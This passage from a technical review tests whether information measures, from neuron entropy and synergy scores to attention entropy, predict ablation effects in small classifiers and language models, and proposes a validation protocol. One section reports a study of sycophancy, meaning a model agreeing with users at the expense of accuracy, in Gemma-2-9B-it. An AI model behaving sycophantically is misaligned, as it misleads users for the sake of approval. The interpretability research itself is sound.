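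This instability matters for IBCircuit because it also trains all its gates together. When several sets of heads would work equally well, a high λ means that a head is in the set one training run selected, and a low λ may mean only that the run selected a different set. The gates also depend on the training target. IBCircuit is trained to reproduce the model's own output, so it should keep the gate open for a negative name mover, a head that normally lowers the correct name's logit. Causal Head Gating is trained to predict the correct next token, so it should classify the same head as interfering and close its gate. The head's activation, and therefore I(X;T), is the same in both cases.

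## Ranking neurons and connections by information, then removing them

IBCircuit and Causal Head Gating fit their gates to the model's predictions. A fairer test of an information measure is to compute it from recorded activations, then remove components and see how much performance drops. Several groups have done this in small classifiers, where single neurons and connections are easy to measure and remove.

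### Three scores for a neuron

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed single units from image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. Selectivity is 0 if a unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Using target information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

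Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, re-examined this finding with three scores. They first reduced each neuron's output to one bit, which indicates whether a ReLU neuron is active or whether a sigmoid neuron's output is above 0.5. The scores are the bit's entropy, its target information, and its "KL selectivity", which is the largest KL divergence between the bit's distribution on any one class and its distribution on all images.

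In a network without randomness, the entropy of a binned output equals I(X;T), so the entropy score measures compression directly. It is also easy to estimate, because the binned output has only two values, there are ten classes, and each validation set has at least 10,000 images. But one bit doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds, so a neuron that is active on every image scores 0 even if its activation varies a lot.

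Some imaginary neurons illustrate how the scores differ when the ten classes are equally common:

| The neuron is active on | Entropy = I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | KL selectivity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| A random half of each class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No images | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron's target information cannot exceed its entropy, so a neuron with almost no entropy can carry almost no information about the class. By this measure, the most compressed neurons are those that rarely change state.

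### Removing neurons from the whole network

Amjad and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For CIFAR-10 they used four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They averaged the results for each setting over 50 networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10.

They ranked the neurons by each score and set them to zero cumulatively from either end of the ranking. Removing one neuron at a time often had almost no effect, because the networks had many more neurons than they needed. If a score tracks importance, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the highest-scoring first should do more.

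Entropy and target information failed this test when all the neurons of the MNIST networks were ranked together. Removing the neurons with the lowest scores did more damage than random removal. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but large in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. KL selectivity did slightly better than random removal on MNIST, but not on FashionMNIST.

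The cause was that all three scores tended to rise with depth, because early neurons detect general features that later neurons combine into features specific to a few classes. In the dropout networks, most neurons in the first layer had less target information than any neuron in the second. Pruning the lowest-scoring neurons therefore removed almost all of the first layer before it affected the second, and the second layer can't work without the first.

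This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose three neurons in the first layer carry 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points, respectively. Three neurons in the second layer carry 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between information and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer, but −0.54 across all six neurons.

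### Removing neurons within one layer

When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer separately, the scores mostly predicted which neurons mattered in ReLU networks. In the first layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing low-scoring neurons did less damage than random removal, and removing high-scoring neurons did more. This held for all three scores, though the effect was weaker for entropy. In the second layer, removing the neurons with the most target information or KL selectivity did the most damage, but removing those with the lowest KL selectivity was also worse than random removal.

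These results count against reading compression as a sign of importance, since neurons with higher I(X;T) mattered more. Some of the rankings' success may come from identifying neurons that do nothing. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify images, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that separates active neurons from inactive ones would do well in such a layer, even if it couldn't rank the active ones. Amjad and colleagues didn't test the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which would better match the idea that important components keep little information beyond the answer.

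The scores were much less useful in other networks. With sigmoid neurons, a neuron's score was only very weakly related to the damage caused by removing it. The results were inconclusive with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples. In networks trained with batch normalisation and dropout, the neurons had higher scores, but removing selected ones had little effect. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this training makes the neurons more redundant.

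Simpson's paradox explains the reversal in their own networks better than it explains the original finding. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and most of the negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 networks came from the early layers, while later layers showed no relation. Combining the layers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Two other differences might account for the rest: Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and they compared each unit's score with the effect of removing that unit alone.

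How important a unit appears also depends on whether performance is measured for one class or across all classes. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues on AlexNet, an image classifier, in which removing the ten most informative units for one class lowered detection of that class by more than 40% on average, although removing single units had little effect on overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that removing single units from a trained network tests whether the network relies on their selectivity, but not whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place.

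### Information flow along connections

In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) asked whether neuroscientists could use recordings alone to determine where to intervene in a brain. In place of brains, they studied small artificial networks trained on biased data. For each connection, they measured the flow of information about the right answer and, separately, about a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not affect the network's answer.

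Their measure has to detect information that no neuron holds alone. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, illustrate this problem with the XOR operation, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Let M be the bit of interest and W an independent random bit. One connection carries M XOR W, and another carries W. Neither connection alone provides any information about M, but a neuron that receives both can recover M. The information appears only when we condition on the other connection, which gives I(M; M XOR W | W) = 1 bit.

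Conditioning on all the other connections at once isn't enough. If two connections carry M XOR W and two carry W, then each one adds nothing to what the other three reveal together, and all four score zero. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore take the maximum over every subset S of the other neurons in the layer:

flow(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S)

flow on a connection = |weight| × flow(V)

Here V is the activation of the neuron that the connection comes from. The number of subsets to check doubles with each additional neuron, so a neuron in a layer of three has 4, and one of 12 attention heads would have 2,048.

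The measure also assigns information flow about M to the connection that carries W, although W was not computed from M. No measure based only on recordings could avoid this, because W and M XOR W have the same statistical relation to M. Telling which of them came from M requires knowing the network's structure or intervening on it.

To estimate the flow, Venkatesh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the answer or the protected attribute from the activations. They converted the accuracies to bits with Fano's inequality, then subtracted one estimate from another to get the conditional information. Both estimates are lower bounds, so their difference may overestimate or underestimate the true value. It can also be negative, in which case they set it to zero.

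### Cutting connections

Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks in each setting, cut one connection at a time, and recorded how much accuracy and bias fell. They measured bias as the information the network's answer gives about the protected attribute. One dataset was synthetic, and another came from US census records, with high or low income as the answer and sex as the protected attribute. In the third, networks sorted MNIST digits into two groups (4 and 9, or 5 and 8), and the protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even.

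The correlations below are positive where larger flows went with larger drops. Each list runs from the earliest layer of connections they measured to the last:

| Network | Answer flow and loss of accuracy | Attribute flow and loss of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 3 hidden neurons | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census data, 3 hidden neurons | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census data, 6 hidden neurons | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
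| MNIST, 30 hidden neurons | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

In the smallest networks, the flow on a connection was a moderate to good predictor of the effect of cutting it, except in the last layer. The two output neurons there encode the same yes-or-no answer, so if a connection to one is cut, the other still carries the answer. In the MNIST network, which is still tiny compared with a transformer, the strongest correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that cutting any single connection has little effect in a network of that size. They also used a faster, correlation-based estimator for MNIST, which may have added error.

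Even the good correlations don't isolate the contribution of information, because the score also includes the connection's weight. A connection with a weight near zero has little effect on the next neuron, whatever information its activation carries, so the weight alone should predict part of the damage from removing the connection. Venkatesh and colleagues don't report how well it does.

Their second experiment tested groups of neurons and connections. They ranked these by the ratio of attribute flow to answer flow and gradually reduced the weights of the highest-ranked ones. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. When they reversed the ranking, accuracy fell and bias rose. On the census data, choosing neurons and connections at random gave results between those of the two rankings, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of weakening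 the network.

The same approach also reduced bias in the MNIST network with a modest loss of accuracy, though it required weakening more neurons or connections. Information flow was thus still useful for choosing a group of connections even when it could hardly predict the effect of cutting a single one. But all these flows measure information about the answer or the protected attribute. The experiments therefore support using target information to guide interventions, but don't test whether low input information can also guide them.

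### Why information and causal role can separate

Better estimates would not remove the gap between information and ablation effects. For example, an input might contain two independent random bits, M and W, and eight other random bits. The right answer, Y, is M XOR W. One unit writes M and another writes W. In the next layer, two units each compute Y from M and W, and the output is correct if either is intact. A third unit in that layer also computes Y, and a fourth copies the eight other bits, but nothing reads these last two units.

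| What we ablate | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit that writes M | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The unread copy of Y | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The unread 8-bit string | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| One of the two copies of Y that the output reads | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Both of those copies | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The unit that writes M has no target information, because M alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but without that unit the network can only guess. The unread copy of Y scores 1 on both target information and the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), and removing it changes nothing. If the network had only one copy of Y that the output reads, that copy would also score 1 on both, but removing it would reduce accuracy to chance. No formula that uses only these two numbers could predict the effect of removal in both cases.

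Venkatesh and colleagues describe the unread copy as a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Multiplying the flow by the weight handles this case, but not one in which the next neuron reads the copy and nothing uses that neuron's output. The 8-bit string illustrates that a component isn't necessarily important just because it retains a lot of information about the input.

Their other counterexample is a gate, which shows that a component can control how much of the answer reaches the output without carrying any information about it. A neuron adds M, which is 0 or 1, to an independent value W, which is 0 or −2, and applies ReLU. The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. The neuron that supplies W carries no information about M, even when we condition on M's neuron. If W takes its two values equally often, the output carries 0.31 bits about M. Setting W to zero raises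 this to 1 bit, because the output then always equals M.

### Redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition is a framework for separating these cases. For two units, it divides their joint information about the answer into four parts. Redundant information is available from either unit, unique information from only one of them (which gives two parts), and synergistic information only from both together. The parts relate to ordinary mutual information as follows:

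I(T₁,T₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(T₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(T₁;Y|T₂) = unique₁ + synergistic

In the imaginary network, M and W have 1 bit of synergistic information about Y, and two copies of Y have 1 bit of redundant information about it. A unit's own target information includes redundant information, which the network may be able to lose without harm, but misses synergistic information. Conditional information does the reverse, so it better matches the effect of removing one unit.

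A full decomposition is impractical beyond a handful of units. It has 4 parts for two units, 18 for three and 7,579 for five, and researchers still disagree about how to measure them. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by using only sums of parts that ordinary mutual information determines. One of these is a neuron's vulnerability, the share of a layer's target information that disappears without that neuron:

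v_j = I(T_j;Y | all other neurons in the layer) / I(whole layer;Y)

They tested it on ten MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of five neurons and activations limited to eight values. They set each neuron to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. The measure's rank correlation with this drop was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers, and 0.72 with all the layers pooled. Weight sizes, activation statistics and a gradient-based importance score did not consistently predict the drop. The gradient-based score also showed a version of Simpson's paradox, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 within layers and −0.30 across them.

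Gutknecht and colleagues then changed the redundancy by retraining networks while switching off one random neuron of a chosen layer at each step. The layer's vulnerability fell by a factor of roughly 100, and the average damage from removing one of its neurons fell from between 2.8% and 16.9% to less than 0.3%. The networks' accuracy barely changed. The effect of ablating a neuron thus depends heavily on what information the neurons around it carry, which measuring that neuron alone cannot detect.

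They also prove how conditional information relates to damage. If the replacement value is independent of the input and the answer, and loss is the average number of bits of surprise at the right answer, then

added loss = I(T_j;Y | other neurons) + added mismatch

The first term is information that no later computation could recover from the layer. The second arises because later weights stay fixed after the ablation, so they may not use the information in the remaining neurons. In the imaginary network, removing both copies of Y that the output reads loses no information, because the unread copy still holds the answer, so all of the damage comes from mismatch. A measure of information can therefore predict only part of an ablation's effect, and the rest depends on how later components respond.

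Vulnerability also becomes uninformative in wide layers. In an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, vulnerability was approximately zero in every layer throughout training when the narrowest layer had 128 neurons. The neurons were so redundant that removing any one of them lost almost no information. The same could happen in a transformer layer whose heads duplicate one another, in which case vulnerability would not help rank them.

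Recent work on language models has found the same problem with single-unit ablation. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one readable unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because training had spread each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly finds that, in an idealised model, a negative ablation result alone is not evidence that a component is unimportant. Information and ablation can also disagree inside attention heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods ranked the same dimension first in only one of five language models.

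## Information measures on attention heads, checked by ablation

Gutknecht and colleagues could measure the information in whole layers because those layers were tiny. Large language models have hundreds of attention heads, and each writes a vector of 64 or more numbers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues made the calculation manageable by replacing each vector with a single number, its length.

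### Scoring heads by synergy and redundancy

They studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they studied experts instead, which are alternative MLPs among which the model routes each token. The method takes five steps:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten for each of six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. Let it generate 100 tokens in response to each.
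2. At every generated token, record the length of each head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each head now has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. Take two heads and measure the mutual information between their two lengths at one token and their two lengths at the next.
4. Divide this information into 16 parts with Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID), which extends partial information decomposition to change over time. Keep the part that is redundant at both tokens and the part that is synergistic at both.
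5. Average each head's two scores over all its partners and prompts. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it.

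### What a vector's length leaves out

Over two tokens, two heads with 64 dimensions each produce 256 numbers, but the lengths of their output vectors are only four numbers. This reduction matters because the method needs an estimate for every pair of heads, and even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same reduction in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, citing memory and tractability.

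Measuring only the length of a head's output discards its direction. If a head writes one vector for Mary and an equally long one in another direction for John, the length carries no information about the name. Soft entropy instead keeps direction and discards length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues themselves call the length a simplification that can't capture everything a head encodes.

The length of a head's output also partly reflects how widely the head spreads its attention. The output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens the head attends to, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. For example, the average of four perpendicular vectors of equal length is half as long as each of them.

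Vector lengths can't carry more total information than the full vectors, by the data-processing inequality, but discarding direction can turn redundancy into synergy. Suppose two heads both write the answer as a direction, and their lengths encode two random bits whose XOR is the answer. Either full vector is enough to determine the answer, but someone who has only the lengths needs both.

### High synergy scores for unrelated heads

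Ordinary mutual information doesn't determine the 16 parts, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. Zhang and colleagues take the smallest amount of information that any of the sources has about any of the targets. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, attribute a minimum rule of this kind to the original study too, which Rosas co-wrote. Applying the formula that Zhang and colleagues print to some imaginary heads, whose lengths have two equally likely values, gives these scores:

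| Pair of heads | Total information, bits | Redundancy score | Synergy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lengths always match, and each determines its own next value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lengths are unrelated, and each determines its own next value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each length varies at random, but whether they match now determines whether they match next | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last pair has information that neither head holds alone, yet the unrelated pair gets the highest synergy score. Each unrelated head carries 1 bit about the pair's next state. The minimum rule compares only the amounts of information, so it counts 1 bit as redundant even though the heads predict different things. The remaining bit of the 2-bit total is then counted as synergy. When ΦID applies the rule to both tokens, lasting synergy comes to 2 bits, and the other parts, some positive and some negative, sum to zero.

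The same thing happens with normally distributed lengths, for which Riedl and Rosas call the minimum rule canonical. They warn that it may be unsuitable for other kinds of data. A head could therefore rank as synergistic mainly because its length is predictable from token to token and unlike the lengths of other heads. The ranking could still help predict ablation effects, because removing a head that duplicates others probably harms a model less than removing one that doesn't. But a high rank wouldn't establish that the head combines information with its partners.

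### Removing and training the highest-ranked heads

In their first test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads or experts cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the damage with that from removing them in five random orders. They measured damage as the average KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' next-token predictions on text the intact model had generated. In all four models, removal in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removal in random order.

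Only the second test, on the MATH set of competition mathematics problems, included redundant heads. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights of selected heads instead of removing them. Accuracy fell the most with noise in the most synergistic quarter of heads, less with noise in random heads, and the least with noise in the most redundant quarter.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on school mathematics problems. They had calculated the scores from its answers to just ten questions. They report the same trend in three Qwen 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts or one family of models.

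Both studies leave open whether a head's score or its layer explains the damage from removing it. Synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, so removing them first can disable most of the attention in a few neighbouring layers, while random removal spreads the losses over the whole model. In the small classifiers of Amjad and colleagues, ranking heads across all layers and ranking them within one layer gave opposite results. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which models lost middle layers without much harm, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the layer explanation. They suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information.

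The training experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and updated only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random half. With reinforcement learning on answer correctness, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Its mean accuracy was about 1.4 standard deviations above that of the random half and 5.0 above that of the redundant half (Hedges' g). These standard deviations measure variation between training runs, so 5.0 can correspond to a modest difference in accuracy if the runs were very similar. With five runs per group, a 95% interval for the 1.4 would be roughly 0 to 2.8.

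Supervised training on worked solutions produced no significant difference between the three halves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to supervised training encouraging memorisation, which any heads can support, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The experiment measures how much a group of heads can improve with training, which may differ from how much the model relies on them before training.

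### The entropy of an attention pattern

Attention entropy is much cheaper to compute, because it needs only the attention weights that the model already produces. If a head gives a share p_i of its attention to token i, its entropy is

−Σ p_i log p_i

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of tokens puts the result between 0, when all attention goes to one token, and 1, when the head attends to every token equally.

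Attention entropy measures how a head distributes attention within one prompt, while I(X;T) depends on how the head's output differs between prompts, so low attention entropy doesn't imply compression. Suppose a head in the first layer always attends only to the first token, so its attention entropy is 0. Its output can carry 1 bit about the prompt if that token is one of two equally likely names, but carries none if the token is always "When". A head that attends equally to every token has the maximum entropy, and its output is an average that may still differ for every prompt.

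In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared attention entropy with ablation effects in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from example rows. It has 18 layers with three heads each. One of their tasks was to predict y = ab + c from a, b and c. In the first layer, Head 0 and Head 2 both had an entropy of about 0.22. Ablating Head 2 in that layer changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer, but ablating Head 0 had almost no effect.

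The results of Gupta and colleagues support their conclusion that concentrated attention is not sufficient for a head to matter, but not their conclusion that it is necessary. On their other task, which has 50 input numbers, the lowest entropy they report is 0.63 for Head 1 and 0.22 for Head 0, yet ablating Head 1 had the larger maximum effect, at 0.035 standard deviations compared with 0.023. They used only three heads per layer and two synthetic tasks, so neither result is certain to hold for language models.

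### An influential head that six measures missed

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They prompted the model to play sycophantic and neutral characters and looked for attention heads that behaved differently between the two. Their six measures included attention entropy and the length of each head's output. They also ablated 96 heads in six layers.

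One head in layer 30 stood out under ablation, but none of the six measures flagged it. Replacing its output with zero had 13 to 23 times the effect of replacing it with an average. Conversely, a head in layer 26 showed the largest shift in attention between sycophantic and neutral prompts, but removing it barely changed the model's output.

The result for the layer-30 head is weaker than it first appears. The ratio divides the effect of zeroing the head by the effect of substituting the average, so it is high when the average is a good replacement. Jain and colleagues interpret a high ratio the opposite way, as a sign that an average can't replace the head's output. The head may therefore write much the same signal on every prompt, like the earlier head that indicates a name comes next. This would explain why measures of change between prompts didn't detect it, and I(X;T) would miss it too.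 The layer-26 head is clearer evidence that a change in attention needn't affect the output.

### Attention entropy in pruning

The best case for attention entropy comes from pruning, which removes heads to make a model cheaper to run. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, start from a standard importance score, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a head were switched off. Two heads with very different attention patterns can get the same importance score, so Choi and colleagues add attention entropy:

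score = α × importance + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy)

They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and remove the heads with the lowest scores. At equal importance, this keeps the heads with more concentrated attention. The table gives BERT's average score on eight language tasks, which was 86.80 before pruning:

| Heads removed | Random | Most concentrated first | Least important first | Lowest combined score first |
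|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

Adding entropy helped most when many heads were removed. The largest gain was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can identify grammatical sentences. With half the heads removed, adding entropy raised the CoLA score from 59.48 to 68.52 (15.2%) and agreement with the unpruned model from 40.84% to 83.13%. On average at that pruning level, though, importance alone beat random pruning by 9.7 points, and entropy added another 1.9. Some of this gain could come from tuning α for each task, since a value close to 1 makes the combined score almost the same as importance alone.

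Removing heads in order of concentration, apparently with the most concentrated first, was worse than removing them at random at 30% and 50%. This suggests that concentrated heads matter more than average, but the removal order is uncertain. Choi and colleagues name the method after "attention deficit", or 1 minus entropy, and removing heads with the smallest deficit first would remove the least concentrated first. Their appendix also prints the combined score with entropy in place of 1 − entropy. If the least concentrated heads were removed first, the results would instead mean that entropy alone is a worse guide than chance. The table has no separate results for the opposite order, which would have settled the question.

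### Groups of heads and single heads

The positive results all concern groups of heads. A score can misjudge many individual heads and still select a quarter or half of all heads better than chance, because its errors partly average out. Large groups also make it easier for a score to succeed by favouring certain layers. The evidence is less clear for smaller groups. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 medium that selected the 25 heads whose attention entropy differed most between two versions of texts containing "again". Switching them off left the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a word) unchanged in one version but changed it in other conditions. On texts with "too", surprisal changed in every condition. This is some evidence that the heads are involved in tracking context, but removing any 25 heads would probably change the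 surprisal of some texts.

The counterexamples from TabPFN and Gemma show that neither concentrated attention nor a large shift in attention is enough to identify an individual head as important. There could still be a weaker correlation across many heads. Testing for one would require comparing heads' scores with the effects of ablating them individually, within each layer.

Even an accurate list of individual effects wouldn't predict the effect of removing several heads. Jain and colleagues measured the KL divergence after removing pairs of heads:

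| Heads removed together | Sum of their separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 3 and 9 in layer 22 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Head 3 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

They call the first pair synergistic and the second redundant, but these labels describe the effects of ablation and can be the reverse of labels based on information. In the imaginary network described earlier, removing both redundant copies of the answer does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Removing both of the units that hold the answer only in combination does less harm than the corresponding sum, because removing either one already reduces accuracy to chance. A researcher checking a ΦID score against joint ablations would therefore have to decide beforehand which pattern counts as confirmation.

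None of these studies estimates how much information about the prompt a head's output retains. ΦID on lengths measures how well two heads' lengths predict their own next values, and attention entropy measures how a head distributes its attention. A head could score high or low on either measure whether it retained almost all of that information or almost none, so the ablation results neither support nor contradict the idea that compressed heads are the important ones.

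## What a validation of the measure would have to show

No study described so far has estimated the input information of single attention heads in an ordinary language model and compared the estimates with ablation effects. A convincing comparison would need four tests, ordered so that each can rely on the earlier ones. For example, if a measure failed to predict ablation effects, the estimator could be at fault unless an earlier test had ruled that out.

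The prediction also has to specify whether more compressed heads matter more or less. A head that writes the same vector every time has the lowest possible I(X;T), so "more compressed heads matter more" is false in any model with many idle heads, such as Murphy's most compressed model. A more defensible prediction is that, among heads with similar target information, those with less input information have larger ablation effects.

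### Recovering known values

The estimator should first recover known values on data with the dimensions and sample size of real activations. For GPT-2 small, that means 64 dimensions and perhaps 2,000 prompts. A researcher can build such data by recording a head's outputs on those prompts and adding noise of a chosen level. The noise distribution is then known, so averaging log ratios of probabilities gives the true information, as Li, Tian and colleagues did for brain cells. This value can't exceed log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. The researcher then runs the estimator on only the noisy samples and compares its result with the true value for every head.

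An error of the same size for every head would preserve their ranking, though it would distort the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). Errors that vary from head to head are worse because they can also change the ranking. The measure fails this test if its errors are as large as the differences between heads, or if its estimates level off below the values that many heads reach. InfoNCE estimates, for example, level off at 7 bits with batches of 128.

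A researcher could also use the calculation with known noise as the measure itself, which would pass this test almost by construction.

### A stable ranking

The ranking of heads should survive a new random seed, a fresh sample of prompts, a larger sample, a different noise level, and a rescaling of each head's short vector and output matrix that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The rescaling test is the simplest, because any change in the score beyond estimation error counts against the measure.

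The noise level is harder to judge, because the true ranking of heads can depend on it. Suppose one head writes a single yes-or-no distinction as +10 or −10, and another writes ten independent distinctions, each as +1 or −1 in its own direction. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first head carries 1 bit and the second carries 10. With a standard deviation of 5, the first carries about 0.91 bits and the second about 0.28, so the second looks more compressed. If plausible noise levels give very different rankings of real heads, "the most compressed heads" has no definite meaning until someone justifies one level, for example by measuring which differences later components respond to.

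Instability also limits what later tests can find. Mechanistic Validity is an online framework that organises existing methods for testing claims about circuits. Its page on measurement, Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory*, treats an observed score as a true score plus noise from the prompts, the seed and the procedure. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If the errors are independent, then approximately

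observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the ablation effects)

If the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.26. A researcher can estimate both reliabilities by splitting the prompts in half and comparing the results. Without these estimates, a weak correlation could mean either that compression is unimportant or that the scores are noisy.

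### Predicting ablation effects on new tasks

The main test is whether the measure predicts ablation effects on tasks that were not used to choose its settings. The researcher would fix the estimator, noise level and ablation method on a few development tasks, then write down predictions for the remaining tasks before ablating anything on them. Bugaud proposes a similar procedure in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, with preregistered predictions tested blind on held-out models, followed by controlled interventions. Fixing the ablation method matters because Li and Janson found that different methods rank the same heads differently.

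The measure should also improve on three cheap predictors:

- **Output norm.** The length of the vector that a head writes takes one recording, and very short vectors can hardly affect the output.
- **Layer.** Depth takes no measurement at all, yet it may predict which heads matter.
- **Attribution patching.** This estimates the ablation effect itself, so it should be the hardest of the three to beat.

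A compression measure could predict ablation effects less accurately than attribution patching and still be useful if it corrected some of attribution patching's mistakes. The fairest comparison therefore fits one prediction from the three baselines and target information, and another that adds input information. If adding input information doesn't improve predictions on the new tasks, the measure has failed, even if it correlates with ablation effects on its own. Compute matters too. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes only 144 runs per batch of prompts, so a measure that works only on that model would save little compute.

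The predictions should also be specific to a task. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* borrows a rule from psychology that two methods should agree more about the same circuit than about different ones. So scores from indirect-object prompts should predict ablation effects on that task better than effects on Greater-Than.

### How much 144 heads can establish

If compression and ablation effects were unrelated, their rank correlation across n independent heads would have a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1). GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the standard error would be about 0.084. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 0.16. A true correlation of about 0.23 would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

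| Heads compared | Standard error | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 144, ignoring layers | 0.084 | 0.16 |
| The 12 heads of one layer | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| The average of the 12 within-layer correlations | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| All 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL | 0.029 | 0.06 |

More prompts would make each head's score more reliable, but they wouldn't reduce these standard errors, which depend on the number of heads. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since heads that back each other up aren't independent cases.

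Researchers should compare heads within layers because depth can affect both a head's estimated information and its influence on the answer. A head in an early layer can influence the answer through every later layer, while a head in the last layer can do so only directly or through that layer's MLP. If estimated information also changes with depth, pooling the layers can create or hide a correlation, as it did for the neurons that Amjad and colleagues studied. Comparing within layers loses almost no precision. The correlation from a single layer of 12 heads is too imprecise to be of much use, but averaging the correlations from all 12 layers gives a standard error of 0.087, compared with 0.084 for pooling.

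Showing that one predictor beats another takes a larger difference in correlation than one might expect. Suppose that, across 144 heads, input information correlates with ablation effects at 0.50, attribution patching correlates with them at 0.35, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.50. The difference of 0.15 is then only just significant.

Trying many versions of a measure makes chance findings likely. Five noise levels and four estimators give 20 versions. If none were related to ablation effects and their results were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one correlation exceeded 0.16 in size. A strict correction for 20 attempts would raise the threshold to about 0.25.

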